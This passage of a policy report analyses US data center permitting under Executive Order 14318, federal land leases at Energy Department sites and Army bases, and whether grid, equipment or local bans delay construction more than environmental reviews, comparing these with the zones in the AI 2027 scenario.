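Biden's order also aimed to speed up construction, but it attached conditions. According to Fist, data centers on the federal sites had to run exclusively on clean energy, and their developers had to meet a first set of security requirements. Data Center Frontier's *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Data Center Construction* also lists high labor standards and engagement with local communities among the conditions. The government was using access to its land to get companies to accept these terms.

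Trump's order has none of these conditions. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal as power sources, but not wind or solar. It mentions security in the qualifying test, requires financial support to be consistent with protecting national security, and makes leases on military bases subject to the bases' security needs. It doesn't require AI companies to protect their models from theft.

Fist had criticized Biden's order for excluding natural gas, doing too little about permits, and requiring too little security. Order 14318 addressed the first two complaints but dropped the security requirements. National security would have justified both fewer environmental rules and more security rules in the Special Compute Zones, whereas in Order 14318 it helps a project qualify for faster treatment but adds almost no requirements for the builder.

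### Rivalry in the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on the same day as the order, is much more direct about the AI race. Its introduction, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, calls global AI dominance the president's vision and the plan a "roadmap to victory". *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* (Lai, 2025) reported that the plan seeks to assert American dominance over China. In a statement released with the plan (White House, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" for economic and national security.

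The plan also links the race to environmental rules. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) quotes its claim that existing permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure at the required speed. This is the third premise of the arms-race argument, that ordinary rules cause a harmful delay. The plan mostly proposes faster review, including more categorical exclusions. It also promises to guarantee security, but the guardrails that the law firm Mitchell Williams quotes are meant to keep equipment from China and other adversaries out of American infrastructure, and don't amount to Fist's bargain with AI companies.

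The plan describes the race as a contest for leadership that America is well placed to win, whereas the presidents in AI 2027 fear particular weapons. Order 14318 doesn't legally depend on the race. A large data center qualifies because of its size, even if its owner plans to use it only for advertising, and it would still qualify if the United States and China signed a treaty. The order has no expiry date, so a future president would have to revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's.

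### New exclusions and water permits

Some of the changes to NEPA came before the order. In April 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality's government-wide NEPA regulations ceased to apply, including the emergency provision that Fist had wanted to use. In May, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that agencies needn't study the effects of separate upstream and downstream projects. Seven agencies then published narrower procedures on July 3, three weeks before Trump signed the order. The order therefore can't be credited with every review that has become shorter since.

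In February 2026, the Department of Energy's *Notice of New Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026) announced an exclusion that covers reactors from siting and construction to decommissioning. The department based it on past experience, current technology and existing regulatory requirements. The exclusion is surprisingly broad, since few of these designs have been built and experience with them must be limited.

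In April, the Council on Environmental Quality replaced its 2010 guidance on exclusions. The new guidance lets agencies adopt one another's exclusions more easily and cite earlier studies as evidence for new exclusions. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026), an exclusion can cut a review from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases.

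The Army Corps of Engineers finished its part in January 2026 by adding AI data centers to the examples listed in a nationwide permit that covers commercial development. Nationwide permits approve certain types of small wetland or stream damage in advance, so a developer doesn't need an individual permit. The Corps considered data centers already covered as a type of commercial development, so Willson (2026) slightly overstated the change when reporting, in *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers*, that they had become eligible.

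The Corps had also considered a separate permit for data centers that would have allowed up to an acre of damage without notifying the Corps first. Although the president had asked for a review with AI in mind, the agency rejected this option on environmental grounds and kept the existing half-acre limit and the duty to notify.

Large sites can far exceed the half-acre limit. In April 2026, the Corps asked for public comments on a Google data center in Little Rock, Arkansas, that would fill nearly 17 acres of wetlands, about 34 times the limit, and more than a mile of streams. Google needs an individual permit and the federal reviews that come with it. The nationwide permit is also suspended in Virginia, the world's largest data center market, where developers use a state program instead.

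Environmental groups object even to the limited shortcut. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* argues that the permits allow builders to destroy protected waters with minimal oversight. The permits may also be vulnerable in court, because the Corps again declined to consult wildlife agencies before issuing them. Mondaq's *Army Corps Reissues and Modifies Nationwide Permits, Adding One New Permit* (2026) recounts that a Montana judge partly struck down a pipeline permit for that reason in 2020, though the Supreme Court put the ruling on hold. If another court ruled the same way, developers who had used the permits could lose more time than they had saved.

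### Air permits

The EPA has gone further with air pollution, and its changes range from faster paperwork to something close to a waiver.

The most useful change for builders is EPA guidance from September 2025 that lets a company start building the "core and shell", such as structural steel and outer walls, before it gets an air permit. According to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, turbines and other equipment that will emit pollution, and their foundations, still have to wait. If the permit takes a year and the shell takes eight months, the company could save up to eight months and would still have to meet the same emission limits. But a state agency may find it harder to refuse a permit when an expensive building is already standing.

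In May 2026, the EPA (2026) proposed a formal rule to the same effect. The agency had hoped to finish the rule by September, but *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) still described it as a proposal on September 10.

Another proposal, from the EPA, would drop the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller pollution sources and let states decide how much participation to allow. Federal law would no longer guarantee neighbors a chance to comment on these permits. Companies have an incentive to qualify as smaller sources because major sources face stricter rules. Harder describes a permit for VoltaGrid, a Texas data center's power supplier, that limits its nitrogen oxides to 49.97 tons a year, just below the 50-ton threshold for a major source. Environmental groups have threatened to sue over two Texas projects, alleging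 that the companies divided or limited them to avoid the stricter rules.

The EPA has also been reconsidering which plants its rules cover. In July 2026, it issued guidance that power plants with no connection to the grid generally fall outside the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) treats this as an exemption. The EPA was interpreting the program, and it didn't exempt data centers by name or free them from other air permits. But plants outside the program don't have to meet its requirements, so the effect on people living nearby is much the same as that of a waiver.

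Some data centers use large numbers of temporary gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. The EPA is considering a rule that would treat some of these turbines as mobile equipment instead of stationary sources of pollution, according to John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council. In January, the agency created an exclusion that would take effect if it later adopted such a rule, though it acknowledged concerns about many turbines running in one place. Elon Musk's company xAI is fighting a lawsuit that partly concerns whether its turbines near the Tennessee-Mississippi border count as mobile. A new rule could help companies argue in future cases that their turbines do.

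Michael Gerrard, who founded the Sabin Center, told Harder that Trump was attempting "a wholesale bypass of environmental law". The EPA says it is streamlining permits without weakening protections. The EPA's description fits the core-and-shell rule fairly well, since the emission limits stay the same. Gerrard's description is a better fit for the Acid Rain guidance and the possible turbine rule, although "wholesale" is too strong because most emission limits, water permits and local rules remain in force.

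Harder also asked the White House about the risk of more pollution. Its spokesman talked about growth and dominance over China in AI but didn't address pollution. He made the arms-race argument in its simplest form, without disputing that the rules protect people.

### Projects, Congress and the courts

On April 1, 2026, the Permitting Council added its first data center project to the FAST-41 dashboard. The project would add two buildings to a four-building QTS campus in Virginia. According to the Permitting Council, QTS welcomed the recognition that data centers are vital to national security. The project still has to go through federal review. Permitting Dashboard's *QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 (RIC5)* (2026) estimates that the reviews will finish on June 11, 2027, more than 14 months after the project joined the dashboard. It listed none of the four processes as complete.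 QTS expects to start construction by January 2028.

A much larger project followed in June. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a planned 10-gigawatt AI complex in Ohio, partly on a former Energy Department site, with its own gas plants. The fortified Chinese zone in AI 2027 draws 2 gigawatts in early 2027. The council's announcement mentions national defense and the global AI race, but the complex still has to go through federal permitting, led by the Army Corps.

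Emily Domenech, who runs the Permitting Council, claims that reviewing a data center, its power plant and its transmission line in parallel cuts review time by 25 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*. The council also reports that FAST-41 projects reach a decision about 18 months sooner than comparable ones. These savings would be large if they held for data centers, but the council is judging its own program, and its first data center won't have all its permits until 2027 at the earliest.

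Congress would have to pass any outright exemption. Anthropic modeled its proposed NEPA exemption on the Building Chips in America Act, a bipartisan 2024 law that exempted some subsidized chip factories from review. A broader permitting bill, the SPEED Act, passed the House in December 2025, but it covered NEPA reviews and related lawsuits in general, not AI zones.

The lawsuits Harder describes challenge particular turbines and permits, not Order 14318 itself. This is unsurprising, since the order mostly directs agencies to write rules and issue permits, which are what opponents can challenge. The legal fights will probably continue project by project, even if courts uphold most of the new rules.

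### Later orders and announcements

On April 20, 2026, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for large-scale energy infrastructure, including data centers, according to Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026). Fist had recommended using the same act to finance power plants and get equipment sooner. The zones, NEPA waivers and security requirements in Fist's plan would each still need further decisions.

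Trump has also responded to local opposition. About 70 percent of Americans oppose data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Harder cites. On October 21, Trump wrote that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and should give or sell any excess to the community or the grid (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity*, 2026). He also suggested that developers pay local people a dividend. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) notes that he gave no amount, eligibility rules or timetable.

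A social media post can't create a legal duty for private companies, so the mandate is closer to political pressure than regulation. It would also fit poorly with the EPA's Acid Rain guidance, because a plant that sold its spare power to the grid would need a grid connection and could then fall back under the program. But the post does show that the administration's policy includes more than removing obligations, since Trump is willing to suggest new ones when voters complain about electricity bills.

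The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that the president was replacing the term "artificial intelligence" through an order on September 29. Federal documents may therefore start to use "superintelligence" to mean existing AI, not the much more capable systems in AI 2027.

### The order compared with the zones

Order 14318 mainly speeds up permitting under existing laws. Some of the rules that followed remove duties from particular plants, but only in limited areas of pollution law. The order doesn't override state environmental laws or county zoning for projects on private land.

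US policy also doesn't give any decisions to an AI. The closest the AI Action Plan comes is recommending that more agencies join PermitAI, an Energy Department project that uses AI to speed up and improve environmental reviews. The software helps officials review projects. The governments in AI 2027 could have used AI this way instead of waiving the rules.

| | Zones in AI 2027 | Executive Order 14318 |
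|---|---|---|
| Rules affected | "Red tape", which the scenario never lists | Federal reviews and permits for environmental effects, species, water, air and contaminated land |
| Area covered | Networks of zones, with no stated size or location in the US | The whole country, one qualifying project at a time |
| Legal basis | None given | Existing statutes, which agencies must still follow |
| Stated reason | An arms race with China | Technological dominance, prosperity and national security, without naming China |
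| Decision-maker | Governments waive the rules, then an AI plans production and instructs the workers | Federal officials decide on reviews and permits, and companies run their own projects |

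## Data centers on federal land and military bases

Leasing federal land to data center developers is the US policy that most resembles the zones in AI 2027. Section 9 of Executive Order 14318 directs agencies to offer sites to these developers. Each site has a boundary, and the government owns the land and chooses the tenant. As landlord, the government can exempt a company from local rules or impose extra ones, and federal agencies have done some of both.

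### Which rules apply on federal land

States generally keep their authority over companies on federal land unless it conflicts with federal law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed that states could not impose land-use planning there, but it treated environmental rules as separate and allowed them.

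A federal enclave is land over which the state has given the federal government exclusive jurisdiction. State laws that took effect after the transfer generally don't apply there unless Congress allows them to. Many bases grew by separate purchases over decades, so an enclave may cover only part of a base.

| Rule | Usual effect of leasing federal land |
|---|---|
| County zoning | Mostly stops applying |
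| NEPA | Applies, because granting the lease is a federal action |
| Historic preservation law | Applies, and the agency must consult tribes with ties to the land |
| Air and water permits | Still apply, and state agencies still issue many of them |
| State utility regulation | Often still applies to the power supply |
| Property tax | The government's land is exempt, but the tenant's interest may be taxable |

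Developers benefit from building on federal land mainly because they avoid county zoning, which is why Anthropic considered it worth undergoing a NEPA review. The zoning exemption is probably less secure for a purely commercial data center than for an Army barracks, because a county could argue that the government is only hosting a private business.

The trade also changes who examines the project. At the Army's sites, the Army Corps of Engineers negotiates the leases and helps with the environmental reviews. In the *Army reaches conditional agreement* announcement described below, the Corps' commander promised to deliver the data centers on "an accelerated timeline". The Corps may still review the projects carefully, but it works for the landlord, which a county zoning board would not.

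### The leasing statutes

The Army relies on 10 U.S.C. 2667, which lets a military department lease land that it wants to keep but doesn't currently need. Leases are normally limited to five years, but the department's secretary can allow a longer one after finding that it would promote the national defense or be in the public interest, so a security reason isn't required.

The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include services related to activity on the land, which seems to cover computing. The statute also allows state and local governments to tax the tenant's interest in the property.

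The Energy Department has its own power, in 42 U.S.C. 7256, to lease out land at facilities it is closing or reorganizing. These leases can last up to ten years, with an option to renew for longer if the Energy Secretary finds that this would serve national security or the public interest. An environmental regulator must first agree that the lease is consistent with safety and public health. At Paducah, which is on the national list of the most polluted sites, that regulator is the EPA. The Atomic Energy Act also gives the department a more general power to lease out property.

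The Interior Department has far more land than the Energy Department or the Army. Its Bureau of Land Management alone manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the West, and can lease it under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976. But that law requires the bureau to write land-use plans with public participation, and to keep them consistent with state and local plans as far as federal law allows. Interior doesn't appear to have announced a data center lease on the scale of the Energy Department's or the Army's.

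The first two laws allow a longer lease when an official cites national security, but none of these laws waives a permit. By contrast, the border-barrier law and the Endangered Species Act let an official remove a legal duty.

### The Energy Department's sites

In April 2025, the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as suitable for AI data centers and set a target of having them running by the end of 2027. It then chose four sites to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have been part of the American nuclear program, so they have large tracts of land and, in most cases, strong connections to the grid.

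Paducah, where the government used to enrich uranium, has the most definite plan of the four. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names Brookfield, an investment company, as the developer of a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra Energy would build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the site. The companies expect to invest more than $100 billion and finish in 2031. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power supply agreement, so the state could delay the federal project.

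The government has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, which once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, at first from natural gas and later from advanced reactors.

The Department of Energy has pulled back from its plans for data centers at Oak Ridge. In October 2025, it asked for proposals for two parcels, of 95 and 150 acres. The larger one included 83 acres of a national historical park, on the site of a plant that enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Pounds reported in August 2026, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that companies had responded but the department was turning them down for now. A spokesman said the department would focus on completing leases in Kentucky and Ohio, and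 that it hadn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

The Portsmouth site in Ohio was not among the first four but has overtaken them. It is another former uranium enrichment plant, and ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes Paducah as the second such plant to be converted. SB Energy is developing the 10-gigawatt complex at Portsmouth, and OpenAI plans to lease most of the campus, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the contracted capacity at 8,024 megawatts, in phases from 2028 to 2032.

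| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | None apparently announced | Not settled | No sign of construction |
| Oak Ridge | None | Not settled | Department turning proposals down for now |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Lease unfinished in August, power agreement awaiting state approval |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | In lease negotiations since July |
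| Portsmouth | SB Energy | About 10 GW, including private land | Federal and state permitting under way |

None of the first four sites appears to have begun construction by early December 2026, and World Nuclear News and the Energy Department don't report a finished environmental review for Savannah River or Paducah. The 2027 target looks very optimistic. Paducah might open its first buildings before the campus is complete in 2031, but opening any in 2027 would require extremely fast progress.

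Paducah and Savannah River together would provide 2.8 gigawatts, less than 6 percent of the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic estimated the American AI industry would need by 2028. Portsmouth would raise the total to almost 13 gigawatts, about a quarter of the estimated need, though much of that capacity would arrive after 2028. Even if every project succeeds, most American data centers will be on private land and subject to county zoning.

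Portsmouth is only partly a federal site. Forster (2026) reports in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* that the developer had applied to the state for a permit to build on private land nearby. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, found further applications to Ohio's environmental agency, including plans for six data center buildings and a large gas plant.

SB Energy also wants a property tax exemption from the county. Pike County (2026) published draft terms in November under which each building would be exempt for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion if it completed all 17 planned buildings. It would owe $120 million of that even if no building ever operated, plus about $5.4 million a year for each working building. If it built only six, the total would be about $607 million. The county was still asking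 for public comments, and with six weeks left in the year, it wrote in the draft that construction was "expected to begin in 2026".

### Army and Air Force bases

The Army chose its first two data center developers in March 2026. *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026) names the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies will pay to build, run and eventually remove the data centers. The Army expects the Fort Bliss site to begin operating in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, and the Dugway site in fiscal 2029.

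Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports a lease length of 50 years. But the March agreements only opened exclusive negotiations, and the Army doesn't appear to have announced a final lease or the start of construction at either base since then. The Army's announcement doesn't include a power figure for either site.

On November 19, the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Companies have until January 18, 2027, to apply. This time the Army mainly wants power plants. According to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026), a company can propose a power plant with or without a data center beside it, but the Army will reject a data center alone.

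These leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and they come with conditions:

- If the grid fails, the plant must restore power to the base within an hour and keep it going for at least 14 days.
- The project must return or save at least as much water as it uses, and should avoid drawing on aquifers.
- The company has to get its own permits, and must restore the land before the lease ends.

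*Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) adds that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run for at least three months without outside supplies. A plant that met only the 14-day minimum would cover about a sixth of that period.

Order 14318 dropped President Biden's conditions for federal sites, but the Army has added conditions through its leases. The Army can refuse to sign a lease unless the tenant agrees to replace the water it uses, which Congress hasn't required of data centers in general. A company may therefore face fewer local rules on federal land but have more obligations than it would on private land nearby.

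The Air Force is further behind. In 2025, it invited proposals for five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia, and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. It later added three sites in Alaska. In 2026, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that the military was still inviting or assessing proposals for most of its newer projects and had no contracts for them.

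### What officials mean by national security

Officials use "national security" to make at least three separate claims about these sites, which would justify different policies.

One argument for using federal land is that the United States has to beat China. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that using federal land at Paducah would help ensure that the country "wins the AI race". An investor in CyrusOne made a similar argument about Dugway, saying that who leads will largely depend on who can build the infrastructure fastest. This arms-race argument applies equally to data centers on private land, so it favors federal land only if building there is faster. That is hard to judge so far. Oak Ridge lost most of a year before the Energy Department turned the proposals down, and Portsmouth has moved quickly partly by adding private land.

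Another claim is that a base can protect the data center. Bases have fences, guards and controlled entry, as China's Tianwan zone does in AI 2027. In its November offer, the Army gives first preference to hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet the intelligence agencies' building standards for Top Secret work, and second preference to ordinary large AI data centers.

That is only a preference, though, and a base's physical security doesn't stop hackers or dishonest employees. If an AI company rented space in an ordinary data center on a base, its models would be safe from theft only if the company also secured its networks and screened its staff. Tim Fist's proposal for Special Compute Zones would have required this of every company inside. The Army's published lease conditions deal mostly with power, water and the land.

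The last claim is that the armed forces need the computing power. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset for the Army". The Washington Times (2026) reported that in exchange for each of the first two leases, the Army will receive a dedicated share of the data center's computing for weapons systems and decision-making. This claim ties a site to national defense most directly, and it would still hold if China stopped racing.

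The government's need for computing is a stronger reason to lease federal land when the government gets a larger share of the computing. If the Army took a tenth of the computing at Fort Bliss, the other nine tenths would be an ordinary business on public land. The Army's need would then be a good reason to build a small military data center, but a weak reason to lease out 1,384 acres. The Energy Department's Paducah announcement doesn't mention any computing for the government, so this argument can't support that project.

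### Objections from neighbors and the official replies

The most common complaint about the military sites is the loss of local control. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) reports that local leaders may be powerless to stop the data centers. Near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, a possible site includes a military recreation area that is one of a local family's favorite places. The family can comment on the environmental review, but the Air Force makes the decision. If the land were private, they could take their complaint to a local planning board.

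KWBU's *El Paso Residents Voice Concerns Over Rapid Rise of Data Centers* (2026) reports that residents of El Paso, next to Fort Bliss, have asked city leaders to do more to regulate future data centers because of their demands on energy, water and land. Their campaign concerns data centers across the region, but new city zoning rules probably wouldn't bind a project inside the base.

Some of the critics are veterans. Kime (2026), in *Veterans call for protecting public lands amid data center push*, describes Veterans for Public Lands as a nonpartisan group founded by former service members. The group wants to protect federal land such as national parks, and it called for a pause on data centers on public land shortly before the Army's November offer became public. Its members probably care about national defense, so their objection suggests that the security argument doesn't settle the matter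 even for people who take it seriously.

The Army is trying to address objections to its data centers partly through the water and power conditions in its leases. It also hopes to avoid the backlash against technology companies by being open and holding community meetings. *US Army plans data center campuses with power generation* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes an assurance that the data centers won't be "just big buildings" in the middle of nowhere with ten employees.

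The data centers would create jobs, but few for the amount invested. Paducah's developers expect 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones from an investment of more than $100 billion, or at least $167 million for each permanent job. Pike County expects about 2,500 permanent jobs at Portsmouth.

In Tennessee, the two counties that contain Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoria on data centers. Pounds notes that these don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning. They probably wouldn't have bound the federal land either. The Energy Department didn't cite local opposition in turning down the proposals, so the moratoria shouldn't be credited with stopping them. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group based in nearby Knoxville, wants an 18-month national moratorium to give governments time to write rules on pollution, costs and transparency.

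Tribes have a stronger formal position than most neighbors. If a lease could damage a place of religious or cultural importance to a tribe, historic preservation law requires the agency to consult the tribe before signing, even if the place is outside a reservation. The agency can still sign the lease over the tribe's objections once it has listened properly and looked for ways to limit the damage.

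### How close the sites come to AI-run zones

The federal sites and the zones in AI 2027 both place selected companies on enclosed land for national-security reasons. At the federal sites, however, the companies plan their own projects, people manage the work, and there are no robot factories. The sites also have no general exemption from the law.

A future government could add factories to these sites without a new leasing law. The military and Energy Department leasing statutes don't limit tenants to data centers, and the department's program for reusing its old sites already lists "advanced manufacturing" as an aim. A robot maker could in principle lease part of the department's Paducah site now. It would still need air and water permits, and its environmental review would probably be harder than a data center's if it used a lot of paint, solvents or metal plating.

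The leases also set limits that the story's zones seem to lack. The size of the plot would restrain an economy that doubled every year, though the 25-year term wouldn't. The 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, or about 60 million square feet, could hold about 13 single-story factories with the floor area of Tesla's in Shanghai, if there were no roads or power plants between them. A company that started with one such factory and doubled its floor area every year would run out of land in less than four years.

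New zones win support easily in AI 2027, but a tenant at Fort Bliss that wanted more land would have to ask the Army, which could refuse. Before agreeing, the Army would have to find land it didn't need and study the effects of building on it.

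## What delays construction, and what waivers could speed up

The arms-race argument depends on the assumption that ordinary rules hold builders back. Rules delay some American data centers, but in 2025 and 2026 developers often waited longer for electricity and electrical equipment than for a federal environmental study. Most of the rules that stopped projects outright were local.

### Federal environmental studies

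Full environmental impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from announcement to publication, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Agencies finished 41 percent of the 2024 statements within two years, which has been the legal deadline since 2023, though they can extend it. The final decision typically came almost three months after the statement was published.

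These figures include periods when work had stopped, sometimes because the company itself had paused the project. A few studies took far longer than most, with 15 of the 1,903 since 2010 taking 13 to 14 years. But the figures predate most of the Trump administration's shortcuts, including the council's final repeal of the government-wide NEPA regulations in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). New studies may well be faster.

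About 99 percent of NEPA reviews end with a shorter environmental assessment or a categorical exclusion instead of a full study. The Transportation Department's assessments took 9.6 months on average.

The council doesn't break its figures down by type of project, so they don't show how many private data centers on private land need a study. Full studies are probably rare for these projects, since they often have no federal involvement and a developer can choose a site without wetlands.

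NEPA can still delay a data center indirectly, because a new transmission line or gas pipeline may need its own federal review. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of most permitting reform, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over a project's life. The group has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the waits for power and equipment lend the claim some support.

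### Electricity and equipment

Companies typically want a gigawatt of power, enough for 750,000 American homes, within about two years, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. The average wait for a grid connection is more than four years in the main US markets and seven in Northern Virginia, according to figures from the property company JLL cited in Spencer Ogden's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?* CSIS's *Large Load Reform* also gives seven years as the longest wait in some regions.

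New power plants also wait in queues to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) found that plants built in 2024 typically took 55 months from requesting a connection to operating, compared with 22 months for those built in 2008. The laboratory's July 2026 update, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, puts the median above five years. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found signs of improvement, with a median of 4.8 years for projects that started operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

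The wait for a grid connection is partly a regulatory delay, which makes it harder to compare delays caused by rules with delays caused by a lack of power. Utilities have to study whether a large new customer would overload their lines, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has told grid operators to show that their terms for large customers allow quick connections while protecting other consumers. A government could also let a zone connect ahead of others already waiting. Several grid operators already have temporary fast-track programs for power plants that would make the grid more reliable.

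But letting one project jump the queue makes others wait longer, and any substation it needs must still be built even if the study is skipped. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally won't connect a customer they can't reliably serve. Some data centers may instead accept a provisional connection, which the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. That could save years without removing anyone's protection, though the data center would need backup power or work it could postpone.

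Waiting for equipment also delays construction. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, or about two and a half years. The largest, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144 weeks. Developers also order gas turbines well in advance. Chevron ordered seven about two years before signing the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. A permit waiver wouldn't speed up any of these deliveries, but a priority order under the Defense Production Act might.

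Analysts disagree about how many data centers are late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate by Sightline Climate, a data company, that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could face delays. Sightline counted only about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States for that year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that checks sites with satellite images, replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that.

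Goldman Sachs expects about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year to arrive on time, compared with 72 percent historically. It names supply chain problems and labor shortages as the most common causes of delay. This is fairly good evidence that permits aren't the main obstacle, but it may understate their effect on projects that haven't started. KRDO reports a JPMorgan estimate that construction hasn't begun on about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027, and some of those projects could be waiting for a permit.

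### Local bans

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and went against data centers in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centers.

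Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) counts at least 76 local governments that had attempted a data center moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, which covers new data centers above 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved one earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

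These bans are much better evidence for the arms-race argument's premise than NEPA is. A company can wait out a two-year study, but a permanent ban forces it to go elsewhere. According to Goldman Sachs, developers frequently apply in several regions at once and proceed only with the most favorable site. A ban in one Ohio town therefore barely affects the industry, but bans in most towns with good power connections would seriously hinder it. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that the midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at risk of new restrictions, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The estimate is of capacity that could face restrictions, not of canceled projects.

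Executive Order 14318 can't remove these bans, because the reviews it speeds up are federal. Congress probably could override many of them, and a federal zone that did so would save significant time, but it would also overrule people who had just voted on the question. Dealing with the causes of their opposition, such as electricity bills, could reduce it. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) describes a Cornell University study of four American grids, which found that data centers paid only 38 percent of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. Making them pay the rest wouldn't satisfy everyone, because neighbors also object to noise, water use and the loss of land.

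### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose a company wants to build a 1-gigawatt data center. It needs permits before it can start building, but it can apply for a grid connection and order transformers at the same time. If P is the time for permits, B the time for building, E the time for equipment to arrive and be ready, and G the wait for the grid, all in months, then:

Total time = the largest of (P + B), E and G

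A waiver sets P to zero. This shortens the project only if P + B is the largest of the three, and by no more than the difference between P + B and the second-largest.

In the table, building takes 24 months, the upper end of Goldman Sachs' range of 18 to 24. Transformers take 30 months to arrive and an assumed three to install. The grid connection takes 48 months, and ordinary permits take an assumed 12. A full NEPA study and the decision after it together take 29 months. The table also assumes that the servers, with their processors and memory chips, arrive before the building is finished in every case.

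| Site | Permits, then building | Transformers ready | Grid connection | Total | Total with permits waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power, ordinary permits | 12 + 24 = 36 | 33 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Grid power, full NEPA study | 29 + 24 = 53 | 33 | 48 | 53 | 48 |
| Own gas plant, equipment ordered two years early | 12 + 24 = 36 | 9 | None | 36 | 24 |

If a project uses grid power and needs ordinary permits, the waiver saves no time, because the finished building would still have to wait for electricity. If it needs a full NEPA study, waiving the 29-month review saves only five months.

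The company with its own gas plant saves a year, provided its turbines arrive early and crews can install them while putting up the building. Fast-tracking the permits from 12 months to four would save eight months.

More companies are choosing to generate their own power, so permits may become a more important cause of delay. But only a limited number can do so soon. The insurance broker Howden estimated that data centers would need up to 110 gigawatts from outside the grid in 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at its 2025 level, and it considered that unlikely.

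Shortening another delay can also make permits matter more. If the government reduced the first company's grid wait to 24 months, the project would take 36 months and permits would be on the longest path. Waiving them would save three months, and then transformers would be the limit. A government that wanted the site quickly should therefore start with the grid.

### Robot factories

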